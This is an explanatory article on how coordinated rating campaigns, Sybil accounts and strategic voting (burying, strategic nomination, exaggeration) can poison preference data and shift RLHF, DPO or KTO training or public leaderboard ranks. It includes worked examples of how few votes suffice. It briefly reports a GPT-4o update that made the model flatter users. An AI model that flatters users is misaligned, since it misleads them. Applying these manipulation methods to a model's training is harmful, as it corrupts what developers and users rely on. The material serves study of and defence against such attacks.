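# Coordinated rating campaigns as attacks on AI models trained from human preferences

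## How ratings from many people shape a model

Most chatbots are trained in two broad stages. First, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Then people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. The second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a model that has been through it is called preference-trained. A rater is anyone whose judgement is recorded, whether a paid annotator, a volunteer or an ordinary user.

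In a coordinated rating campaign, several raters, or one party with several accounts, submit agreed ratings to change a result, much as a bloc of voters might agree to vote strategically in an election. The result may be a trained model's behaviour or only its position on a public leaderboard. A campaign's effect depends on who may rate, how the developer pools the ratings, and how strongly training then shifts the model toward the pooled preferences.

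### From a click to a pooled dataset

Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether rent control works. The system shows two answers, A and B, and the person clicks A. The developer now has a pairwise comparison, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label marking A as the winner. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing such data, lists these items, often with a timestamp, as what an analyst can typically observe. The record contains neither the person's reasons nor any sign of whether the click was sincere.

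The developer then adds the comparison to a pool. If several people judged the same answers, the developer may first combine their verdicts, for instance by majority rule (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as anonymous pooling, which largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. Standard training treats disagreement as noise around one preference that all raters share. Both practices help a coordinated campaign, because they make it hard to distinguish its votes from other votes and its disagreement with other raters from noise.

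A small group of raters can have a large effect on a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training became a template for later chatbots. A team of 40 contractors labelled the data, and the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

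### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn clicks into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means working out the scores from the votes. If 100 raters compare A with B and 60 choose A, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If a coalition then adds 25 votes for B, the count becomes 60 to 65 and A's lead becomes ln(60/65), or −0.08, so B now has the higher score even though none of the original raters changed their mind. With many answers and raters of differing tastes, the pooled scores behave like a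 Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it is ranked above, summed over voters.

### How training uses the votes

Developers cannot collect votes on every possible answer, so they usually train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly raters would score an answer nobody has rated. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. The network often starts as a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training lowers $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winning and losing answers and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the size of the push equals the probability the network had given to the opposite outcome. If the network gives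 A a 73% chance of winning, a vote for A produces a push of 0.27 and a vote for B produces a push of 0.73. A false vote against a clear favourite therefore moves the scores more than an honest vote for it. Because the same network scores answers to every prompt, a vote on one question also shifts the scores on similar questions.

Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model close to where it started, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results so that they total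 one. A small $\beta$ therefore magnifies small differences in reward. In a toy case where A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the honest 60–40 vote produces a model that answers A 98% of the time. With the coalition's 25 votes added, the model answers B 69% of the time. These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how a particular chatbot would behave, because real training seldom reaches the exact solution and real models have far more than two answers available.

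Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula so that an answer's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the developer can train the language model on the comparisons directly:

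$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers. Training on each comparison makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the effect is larger when the model's implied reward is higher for the rejected answer. A false label therefore affects the language model directly, and the developer has no separate reward model to test beforehand.

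Both methods need pairs of answers, but *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single upvote or downvote can be enough. The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, is named after the two psychologists who described how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. For each marked answer, the program computes how much more likely training has made that answer and compares this with a reference point, which is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. Training pushes upvoted answers above the reference point and downvoted answers below it, and pushes less once an answer is far from it on either side. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Developers want single marks because they are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, and a campaign can supply them without waiting for a suitable second answer to compare.

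DPO and KTO can also differ when raters contradict each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a model trained to the DPO optimum may still favour the minority's answer if the starting model favoured it strongly enough. In the toy case, with raters split 60–40, the starting model would have to favour that answer by more than about 58 to 1. A KTO update that weighs upvotes and downvotes equally makes the majority's answer more likely relative to the minority's. This protects the majority from a small coalition, but it helps the coalition once its votes outnumber the rest.

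Large products mix these techniques. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with a combination of Bradley-Terry reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. Predictions of users' reactions had a supporting role because those reactions stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. A campaign among Meta's users would therefore have influenced one of the weaker training signals. The weight given to user feedback can change from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that gave user feedback a larger role, after which the model began flattering users.

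### Who rates, and what they control

Paid annotators often control little besides the label. The developer hires them, picks the prompts and decides how much work each of them gets. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, with a limit of 200 per user ID. OpenAI also screened applicants for agreement with its researchers, and Coyne reports a soft cut-off at 75%. In work published the same year, Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement and removed only a few who supplied very poor data. An organised group with unusual views would have found it easier to stay in Anthropic's pool. Some annotators also control the prompt. In part of Meta's work, they chatted with an AI character and rated its replies turn by turn.

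Volunteers built OpenAssistant, one of the public datasets on which Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO. They wrote prompts and replies and ranked them, contributing as much or as little as they liked. Anyone who trains on such a dataset uses its labels, regardless of who supplied them.

Users of a finished product write their own prompts, choose which answers to rate, and can return as often as they like. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may bring the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores a conversation with such feedback for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it. The separation protects privacy but presumably also makes it harder to notice during training that one account cast many of the votes.

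The weight of a user's vote depends on how many others vote. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a "Love" reaction. They built a training set of one million examples and raised the share with Love reactions to 10%, so each reaction counted for far more than it would have at its usual rate. They described user feedback as "occasionally adversarial" and left adversarial examples in the set, relying on a separate safety reward to limit their effect.

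The code editor Cursor has an autocomplete model that handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate its reward as 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts and −0.25 for one the user rejects. A few thousand hostile clicks would be a tiny share of the model's traffic. However, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that users' responses to Cursor's coding agent can lead to a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. That schedule leaves staff little time to look for anything the tests miss.

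Public leaderboards are the source of ratings most open to the public. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The platform chooses the models, and its April 2026 sampling policy requires at least one model in every contest to be publicly available. The votes mainly determine rankings, but they can also end up in training data. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, promised to publish 20% of its vote data periodically and offered early access to companies that wanted to improve their models. Companies can also test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for a stable rating, unless the company withdraws the model sooner. The company receives the results privately.

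Some developers now use a language model instead of people to do the rating, a practice Coyne calls a major new trend. A campaign can't submit ratings there, so it would have to influence training through the human ratings that are still used.

### What makes a set of ratings a campaign

A campaign requires raters to act by agreement and to aim at changing a result, and careless raters do neither. If 25 people had clicked at random on the pair of answers above, they would have split about evenly, and A would have kept its lead at something like 72 to 53. But errors don't always cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A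 lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence that someone organised the raters.

A single rater may also submit ratings that differ from their real preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) modelled a labeller who receives a fixed set of examples and misstates their preferences to pull the final model towards their real ones. They proved that in the worst case a single labeller can almost completely spoil the result of one existing training method. In their setup, however, the algorithm has a record of which person gave each label. A lone rater in a large anonymous pool has only as much influence as their own votes, which is the reason to recruit others.

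Instead of recruiting people, an attacker can use Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as different people. Five hundred Sybil accounts can cast the same votes as five hundred recruits. An identity check can stop only the Sybil accounts, because the recruits are real people.

A coalition can be hard to distinguish from a group of people who honestly share a view. If the group's members rate independently, they are neither misreporting their views nor running a campaign, yet their labels may match a coalition's exactly. A record of the prompt, answers, label and time cannot distinguish the two. Brigading, in which many people arrange to vote the same way on a target, is harder to classify because the voters coordinate but may all be sincere. Whether a developer should discount their votes depends partly on whether raters are there to apply the developer's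 standards or to represent the public.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker's broadest goal is to shift a model's general tone or politics. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of labellers who misreport their preferences to amplify particular biases and favourable narratives. This requires influencing ratings across many subjects, so that the reward model learns a general trait rather than an opinion about one question. An experiment by Han and colleagues shows how readily tone can change. When they gave predicted Love reactions a weight of 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, Love reactions rose by 28% in live tests; at a weight of 0.1, they rose by 9.7%. The answers became noticeably more bubbly, and pushing too hard on the same reward produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The feedback was ordinary, so the experiment shows that ratings can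 shift a model's tone but leaves open how many organised votes an attacker would need.

Attackers may have a narrower goal, such as making the model recommend a certain product or give a particular account of a historical event. Honest raters may rarely see prompts on the subject, so a small coalition could supply most of the relevant votes. The coalition needs a way to raise the subject, which is easier for users and volunteers than for annotators who work through prompts the developer has chosen.

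Other attackers may care only about a competitor's rank. The commercial stakes are considerable. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluations bring in an annualised 100 million dollars. This kind of attack can succeed without anyone retraining a model, because the rank changes when the platform recalculates its scores. But the platform hides the models' names during the vote, so the attacker must first work out which answer came from the target.

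## Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

When raters disagree, fitting one Bradley-Terry score to each answer still produces a ranking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this ranking is the same one a Borda count would give. Voters can gain under a Borda count by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that raters have the same incentive.

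### Why the scores follow the win totals

Suppose many raters compare several answers to one prompt, and every pair of answers comes up equally often. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of raters who chose $a$ over $c$. The fitting program looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Raising the score of $a$ makes its recorded wins more probable and its recorded losses less probable. At the best fit these two effects cancel, which happens when

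$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins per rater that the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually had. The fit therefore reproduces each answer's total wins, even if it gets some individual pairs wrong.

Adding one half to both sides, as though $a$ had also tied with itself, turns the left side into $F(r_a)$, where $F(r)=\sum_c \sigma(r-r_c)$, summing over all answers. $F$ is the same function for every answer and increases with $r$, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. A rater who ranks all the answers gives each one a win for every answer ranked below it, so an answer's total number of wins is its Borda count.

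Two common variations leave this order unchanged. The first is a small penalty on large scores, which developers often add because an answer that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that this penalty adds another increasing term to the left side. The second is DPO. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with enough data, its implied rewards also follow the Borda order.

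The proof assumes unlimited votes and lets every answer have its own score, whereas a reward model is a network that scores similar answers alike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Dai and Fleisig with a related concern, that an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write any number of answers and changes as the data come in. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Raters valued each option below 0.8 at the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued it at twice the number and half at zero. The average value kept rising past 0.8, but the Borda count dropped sharply, and the learned scores dropped with it.

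The researchers also trained reward models on a real dataset in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They then used the models to compare safe answers with "jailbroken" ones, in which a chatbot had complied with a harmful request. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the jailbroken answer higher in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. This intermediate result is consistent with a Borda count, but many other ways of averaging would also have produced one.

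A Borda count can rank another option above the majority's favourite even when everyone is honest. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red comes first with 7 pairwise wins, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, because nobody ranks it last. Blue is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same effect in chatbot training, where an answer can score highly by being consistently acceptable against many alternatives. A model's departure from majority opinion is therefore not enough to show that a campaign took place.

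### When some pairs come up more often

The simple win count applies only if every pair appears equally often. If the developer draws the two answers independently and some answers are more common than others, the scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which beating a common answer counts for more than beating a rare one.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of raters and three answers. Under the assigned values, the second answer narrowly beats the first, by 50.2% to 49.8%, but the first beats the third 57.5% of the time and the second beats it only 52.0% of the time. The second answer has the highest score when the third makes up 2% of the answers shown, but the first overtakes it at 4%. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more votes wouldn't prevent the reversal because the example already assumes unlimited data. The researchers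 found a similar reversal using a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight among the four possible responses changed which one came first.

The Borda result can fail altogether when the choice of one answer affects the choice of the other, for example when a developer tends to pair certain kinds of answers. Each answer is then compared with a different mix of answers, so no single function $F$ links wins to scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the outcome can be for raters. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average benefit that any permitted model could give raters, divided by the average benefit that the trained model gives them. For RLHF, worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with how reliably raters pick the answer they prefer, even when the two answers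 are drawn independently. It can be unlimited when the draws are linked.

A campaign can therefore gain influence by controlling what gets compared, separately from how it votes. Users and volunteers have more of this control than paid annotators do.

### Burying a rival

Burying means ranking a strong rival below options one likes less. Suppose 100 raters compare all three pairs of answers A, B and C. From best to worst, 49 raters rank them A, B, C; another 49 rank them B, A, C; and 2 rank them C, B, A. B beats A by 51 to 49, and A and B each beat C by 98 to 2. In total, B has 149 wins, A has 147 and C has 4.

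Three of A's supporters now report the ranking A, C, B. They had already chosen A over both rivals, so they cannot add to its wins, but by choosing C over B they take three wins from B. A now leads B by 147 wins to 146. B still beats A by 51 to 49 and C by 95 to 5, so it remains the Condorcet winner in the falsified data.

The fitted scores change only slightly, from a lead of about 0.04 for B to a lead of about 0.02 for A. Training can magnify this change. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model that exactly solves the training problem goes from answering B about 60% of the time to answering A about 55% of the time.

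B's supporters can use the same tactic. If two of them report the ranking B, C, A, B regains the lead. If all of A's supporters report B last and all of B's supporters report A last, C comes first, although 98 of the 100 raters like C least.

| Reports | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 147 | 149 | 4 | B |
| Three A supporters bury B | 147 | 146 | 7 | A |
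| Two B supporters also bury A | 145 | 146 | 9 | B |
| All 98 supporters of A and B bury | 98 | 100 | 102 | C |

In this example, C can take the lead only if at least 97 of those 98 raters bury. With 48 burying on each side, B would still finish one win ahead. Burying is therefore a small risk for those who do it while they are few. The risk grows if both camps organise, or if the supposedly harmless third option has more support than the buriers think.

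The manipulation works because A's position depends partly on votes in which A does not appear. Checking only the comparisons that involve A would reveal nothing unusual, since none of those votes changed. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in public rankings of AI models. Its simulated attacks on Arena data included votes on pairs that did not contain the promoted model.

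Burying is harder with real training data than in the example. The coalition has to know which rival is the main threat and encounter that rival alongside a weaker answer. As Procaccia and colleagues note, a newly generated answer may appear in only one comparison. The coalition would then have to bury a kind of answer, such as one with a particular political slant, and rely on the reward model to generalize to similar texts.

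### Similar answers and busy raters

Adding an option can change the winner even if every vote is honest and nobody changes their opinion of the existing options. If the 100 honest raters also compare A′, a slightly worse copy of A that everyone ranks just below it, A gains 100 wins because every rater prefers it to the copy. B gains only 51, because the 49 raters who prefer A to B also prefer the copy to B. The totals become 247 for A and 200 for B, so A now leads.

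Fleisig and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect strategic nomination. The added option only has to lose to A and beat B often enough, and it need not resemble A. A company could enter extra models on a leaderboard, or a contributor could write extra replies for a volunteer dataset.

Near-copies can also arise by accident, because language models often produce similar answers. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit is sensitive to them. To illustrate the problem, they had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but descriptions about art had the highest after near-duplicates were added. The researchers designed the case to expose the weakness and did not claim that such strong effects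 are common. To fix the problem, they proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

A rater who labels more items also has more weight. The fit counts comparisons, and an anonymous pool does not record how many people made them. If one person had done the labelling of all three buriers in the example, they would have changed the winner alone, with 3% of the labels. The average contractor on InstructGPT's team of 40 supplied 2.5%. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that anonymous training already assigns weights to people through the make-up of the labelling pool, even if the developer never chose those weights. Limiting how much each person can label therefore also limits their influence, provided that each account belongs to a different person.

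### Exaggerating the strength of a preference

A single comparison records which answer the rater chose, but not how strongly they prefer it. Over many comparisons, a stronger preference produces more consistent choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who slightly prefers one kind of answer might choose it 60% of the time, while a rater with a strong preference chooses it almost always. A rater with a slight preference can therefore fake a strong one by always choosing that kind of answer.

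Over 100 comparisons, the honest rater's votes split 60 to 40, a net contribution of 20. The exaggerator's votes split 100 to 0, a net contribution five times as large. This manipulation is harder to recognise than burying because the exaggerator always votes for the kind of answer they really prefer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such exaggeration always benefits the rater in a simplified model of pooled training. They assume that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, that each rater supplies a fixed share of the labels on every question, and that the trained model faces the same mix of questions as the raters did. The trained model then has the same average effect on people's welfare as a procedure that picks a rater at random for each question, in proportion to their share of the labels, and copies that rater's choice. A rater who multiplies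 all their reported preferences by any number above one makes their contribution more decisive, and so gets a better result. Doubling that number improves the result again, so no level of exaggeration is optimal.

The advantage disappears if raters already choose their preferred answer every time, because they can't become more consistent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is then strategyproof, meaning that no single rater can gain by misreporting. In the burying example, three people still gained even though everyone was perfectly consistent, because the developer used the scores differently.

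In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, the trained model chooses between pairs of answers, and raters care about the result on every pair. Burying B does not help A in this setting. The model still picks A as often as before, because the fit reproduces A's 147 wins, but it picks C over B slightly more often, which A's supporters dislike. Burying helps when the developer trains the model to favour whichever answer has the top score, because small changes in rank then matter a great deal. Chatbot training pushes the model towards the top-scoring answer, more strongly when $\beta$ is low, so the strategyproofness result is little reassurance for models trained that way.

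### One rater and a feature nobody values

Some methods record who gave each label, estimate each rater's preferences separately and then add up the estimates. This avoids treating disagreement as noise, but it can give a rater who exaggerates even more power. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this problem in Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that chooses the policy with the highest total reward across raters, using cautious estimates where data are scarce.

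The first example has two raters and two features. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. Answer $a$ has half a unit of each, and answer $b$ has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Honest reports give $a$ a total of 1 and $b$ a total of 0.75, so the method chooses $a$. Rater 1 then pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. The reported total for $a$ falls to 0.5, so the method chooses $b$, and rater 1's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. As with burying, the rater gains by pretending to dislike something they don't object to.

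Their Proposition 3.4 shows how much harm one person can do. In a version of its construction with small numbers, eleven raters judge two answers on accuracy, praise for a certain product, and a third feature nobody cares about, such as a quirk of punctuation. The method lets a rater place a weight of up to 10 on a feature.

- Answer $a$ has 0.99 units of accuracy and nothing else.
- Answer $b$ has no accuracy, 0.1 units of product praise and 0.995 units of the punctuation quirk.
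- Ten raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and ignore the other features. The eleventh gives product praise a weight of 1 and ignores the rest.

With honest reports, $a$ totals 9.9 and $b$ totals 0.1, so the method chooses $a$. The eleventh rater then labels as though they gave the punctuation quirk a weight of 10 and cared about nothing else. The reported total for $b$ becomes 9.95, just above the 9.9 for $a$, and the method switches to $b$. The raters' real total benefit falls from 9.9 to 0.1. Reducing the amount of product praise further can bring the real benefit of the chosen answer arbitrarily close to zero.

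The eleventh rater exaggerates their liking for the punctuation quirk because $b$ has so much of it. Claiming to love product praise just as strongly would have added only 1 to the total for $b$, which contains so little of it. It also helps that the other raters are indifferent to the quirk, so they give it no negative weight to offset the false enthusiasm.

This is a worst case that depends on the other ten raters having mild preferences and on a limit on reported weights high enough for one person to match all ten combined. If the method had capped weights at 1, the same lie would have raised the total for $b$ only to about 1. The proof also assumes unlimited data from every rater, so that the method learns the false preference exactly.

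An anonymous pool would have limited the damage in this example. If all eleven people had voted equally often on this pair of answers, the liar would have supplied one vote in eleven, however strong the pretended preference. The ten honest raters would each have chosen $a$ about 73% of the time, so $a$ would have received about 66% of the votes. Pooling caps each person's influence at their share of the labels. But when honest raters don't care about a feature, their votes on it split roughly evenly, and a modest bloc that always votes the same way can decide the majority.

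## How much a coalition can gain under any voting rule

A developer who replaces the Borda count to prevent burying and exaggeration cannot remove every incentive to misreport ratings. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more possible winners, every voting rule that doesn't hand the decision to one voter sometimes rewards misreporting. How much this matters in practice depends on how often voters can gain by misreporting and how many votes a coalition needs to do so.

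### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and choose one winner without using chance. As Gibbard (1977) put it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, every such rule has at least one of these properties:

- One particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners.
- No more than two options can ever win.
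- In some situation, some voter can gain by misreporting.

A case with two voters, Ann and Bob, shows the source of the difficulty. Once Bob has voted, Ann's menu is the set of outcomes she can get by changing her ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest ballot must get her the outcome she likes best on the menu, or she would submit a different one. Suppose Bob ranks the options A, B, C, and his ballot leaves Ann a menu of A and C. If Ann ranks them B, C, A, she gets C, which Bob likes least. If Bob had pretended to like B best, both ballots would have had B on top, and a strategyproof rule that ever lets B win must then choose B. Bob would have gained by lying, so such a rule can't give Ann this menu.

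Similar arguments show that the menu must contain either all three options, in which case Ann decides the outcome, or only Bob's favourite, in which case Bob does. The full proof shows that the same person must decide the outcome for every set of ballots, and extends the argument to more voters and options.

The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. If the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite, choosing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof. A vote between only two answers is also strategyproof, because a rater who prefers A can only hurt A by voting for B. Training loses this protection when it combines comparisons among many answers into one set of scores. Replacing rankings with grades doesn't restore it, because the more general version described in Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* also covers graded ballots.

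### Rules that use chance

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so its training resembles a voting rule that assigns each answer a probability more than one that names a single winner. Gibbard studied probabilistic rules in a 1977 paper. He called a rule strategyproof if no voter can improve their expected result by misreporting their preferences, however strongly they prefer some options to others.

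Some rules pass this test. One draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A voter who lies in that vote can only help the option they like less. A third rule tosses a coin to choose between these two methods. Gibbard called all three unattractive, but proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules that either let one voter decide or restrict the result to a fixed pair of options. If the rule must also avoid any option that everyone ranks below some other option, the only rules left are those that pick one voter by lottery and adopt that voter's first choice.

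The strategyproofness result of Wojtowicz and colleagues fits this pattern because the pooled training they studied has the same average effect as copying a randomly chosen rater. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) tries to avoid Gibbard's result by protecting only against voters whose preferences belong to a specified set.

A coalition may be able to gain by misreporting even under a strategyproof lottery. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer and get almost nothing from anyone else's favourite, but all of them like a compromise answer nearly as much as their own favourite. If the developer picks one rater at random and uses that rater's top answer, each rater has a 10% chance of getting their favourite. If two raters agree to put the compromise first, each gives up that 10% chance for a 20% chance of something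 almost as good. The other eight also gain, because the compromise replaces two answers that were nearly worthless to them. Coordinated misreporting can therefore make everyone better off, but it may not when raters' interests conflict.

### The cost of making training strategyproof

Kleine Buening and colleagues used the same arrangement of preferences to show how much benefit raters can lose under a strategyproof method. They judged a trained model by its average benefit to $k$ raters. They proved that, in the worst case, every strategyproof method falls short of the best possible average by at least $(k-1)/k$, on a scale where the best is close to 1 (Theorem 3.5). Expressed as a ratio, the method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average in the worst case (Corollary 3.6).

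The proof turns an election into a training problem. There is one prompt, and each possible answer is a candidate. A rater values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and all others at close to 0. Any strategyproof training method is then also a strategyproof voting rule, so Gibbard's results apply to it.

If the method always follows one rater, that rater might slightly prefer $a$ to $b$ while everyone else ranks $b$ first and $a$ last. Choosing $a$ then gives the raters a total benefit of about 1, when $b$ would have given nearly $k$. If the method can choose only between two fixed answers, both may be nearly worthless to everyone. A lottery over such rules fails when the raters have different favourites but share a second choice. Following a random rater gives a total of about 1, when the shared second choice would have given nearly $k$. Fixed pairs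 rarely help, because the proof uses so many possible compromises that the pairs seldom include the right one. With 40 raters, the size of the InstructGPT team, the average benefit per rater would be about 0.025 when nearly 1 was available.

"Worst case" here refers to the raters' preferences. All the raters in these examples are honest, and the loss comes from using a strategyproof rule, meaning one that never rewards dishonesty. The preferences are also extreme, so the theorem doesn't predict how much a real model would lose. If 90% of raters had the same favourite, for example, copying a random rater would choose it 90% of the time. The theorem also places no limit on ordinary RLHF, which isn't strategyproof.

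The result rules out guaranteeing both that nobody can gain by lying and that the model serves its raters well, whatever their preferences. Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't help, and the best possible guarantee becomes weaker as the number of raters grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit with a median-based method, but it requires extra assumptions and leaves a small incentive to misreport. A developer who accepts such an incentive still needs to know how large a coalition would have to be to exploit it.

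### Why a few thousand votes can outweigh a million

Suppose a million honest people vote independently between A and B, and each is equally likely to choose either. The lead will have a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, the square root of a million. A coalition then adds 2,000 votes for B. B loses only if the honest voters favoured A by more than 2,000 votes, or two standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2%. The coalition has raised B's chance of winning from 50% to about 98% with 0.2% of the votes. A coalition of 1,000 would have raised it to 84%, and one of 100 to 54%. Small coalitions can have this much influence because independent votes mostly cancel out, leaving a lead small enough for a few coordinated votes to overturn.

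*Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) proves a general version for the Borda count and other rules that award points by rank. With $n$ independent honest voters, a coalition that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ becomes almost certain to have no effect on the winner. Honest voters may have different leanings, as long as their votes retain some randomness. For coalitions that grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ but remain a vanishing share of the electorate, the paper also assumes that all honest voters have the same leanings. If several options tie for the highest expected score, such a coalition can almost certainly make any of them win.

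Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the analysis to nearly all common voting rules. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, showed that as $c$ increases, the chance that a coalition of $c\sqrt{n}$ voters controls the result rises smoothly from zero to one. They also showed that a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ suffices under any rule that treats voters equally, provided that honest voters vote independently, each possible ranking has some chance of appearing, and each option has a real chance of winning.

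But the required multiple can be very large. With three equally popular options, the formula in the proof guarantees a 98% chance of control only when $c$ is about 570, which means 570,000 people in an electorate of a million. The guarantee is conservative because it covers many rules. In the two-option case above, $c$ needs to be only 2. The theorem shows how the necessary coalition grows with the electorate, but it can't be used to reliably estimate the number of people needed for a particular dataset.

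Making the last-placed option win can be harder than changing the winner in some other way. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, showed that the chance that at most $B$ of $n$ voters can change the winner in their favour grows in proportion to $B/\sqrt{n}$ until it levels off. Under the Borda count and most similar rules, however, their chance of making the last-placed option win is proportional to $(B/\sqrt{n})^{m-1}$, where $m$ is the number of options. With four options, doubling the size of a small coalition makes it twice as likely to change the winner in its favour, but eight times as likely to make the last-placed option win.

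### When honest voters have a clear preference

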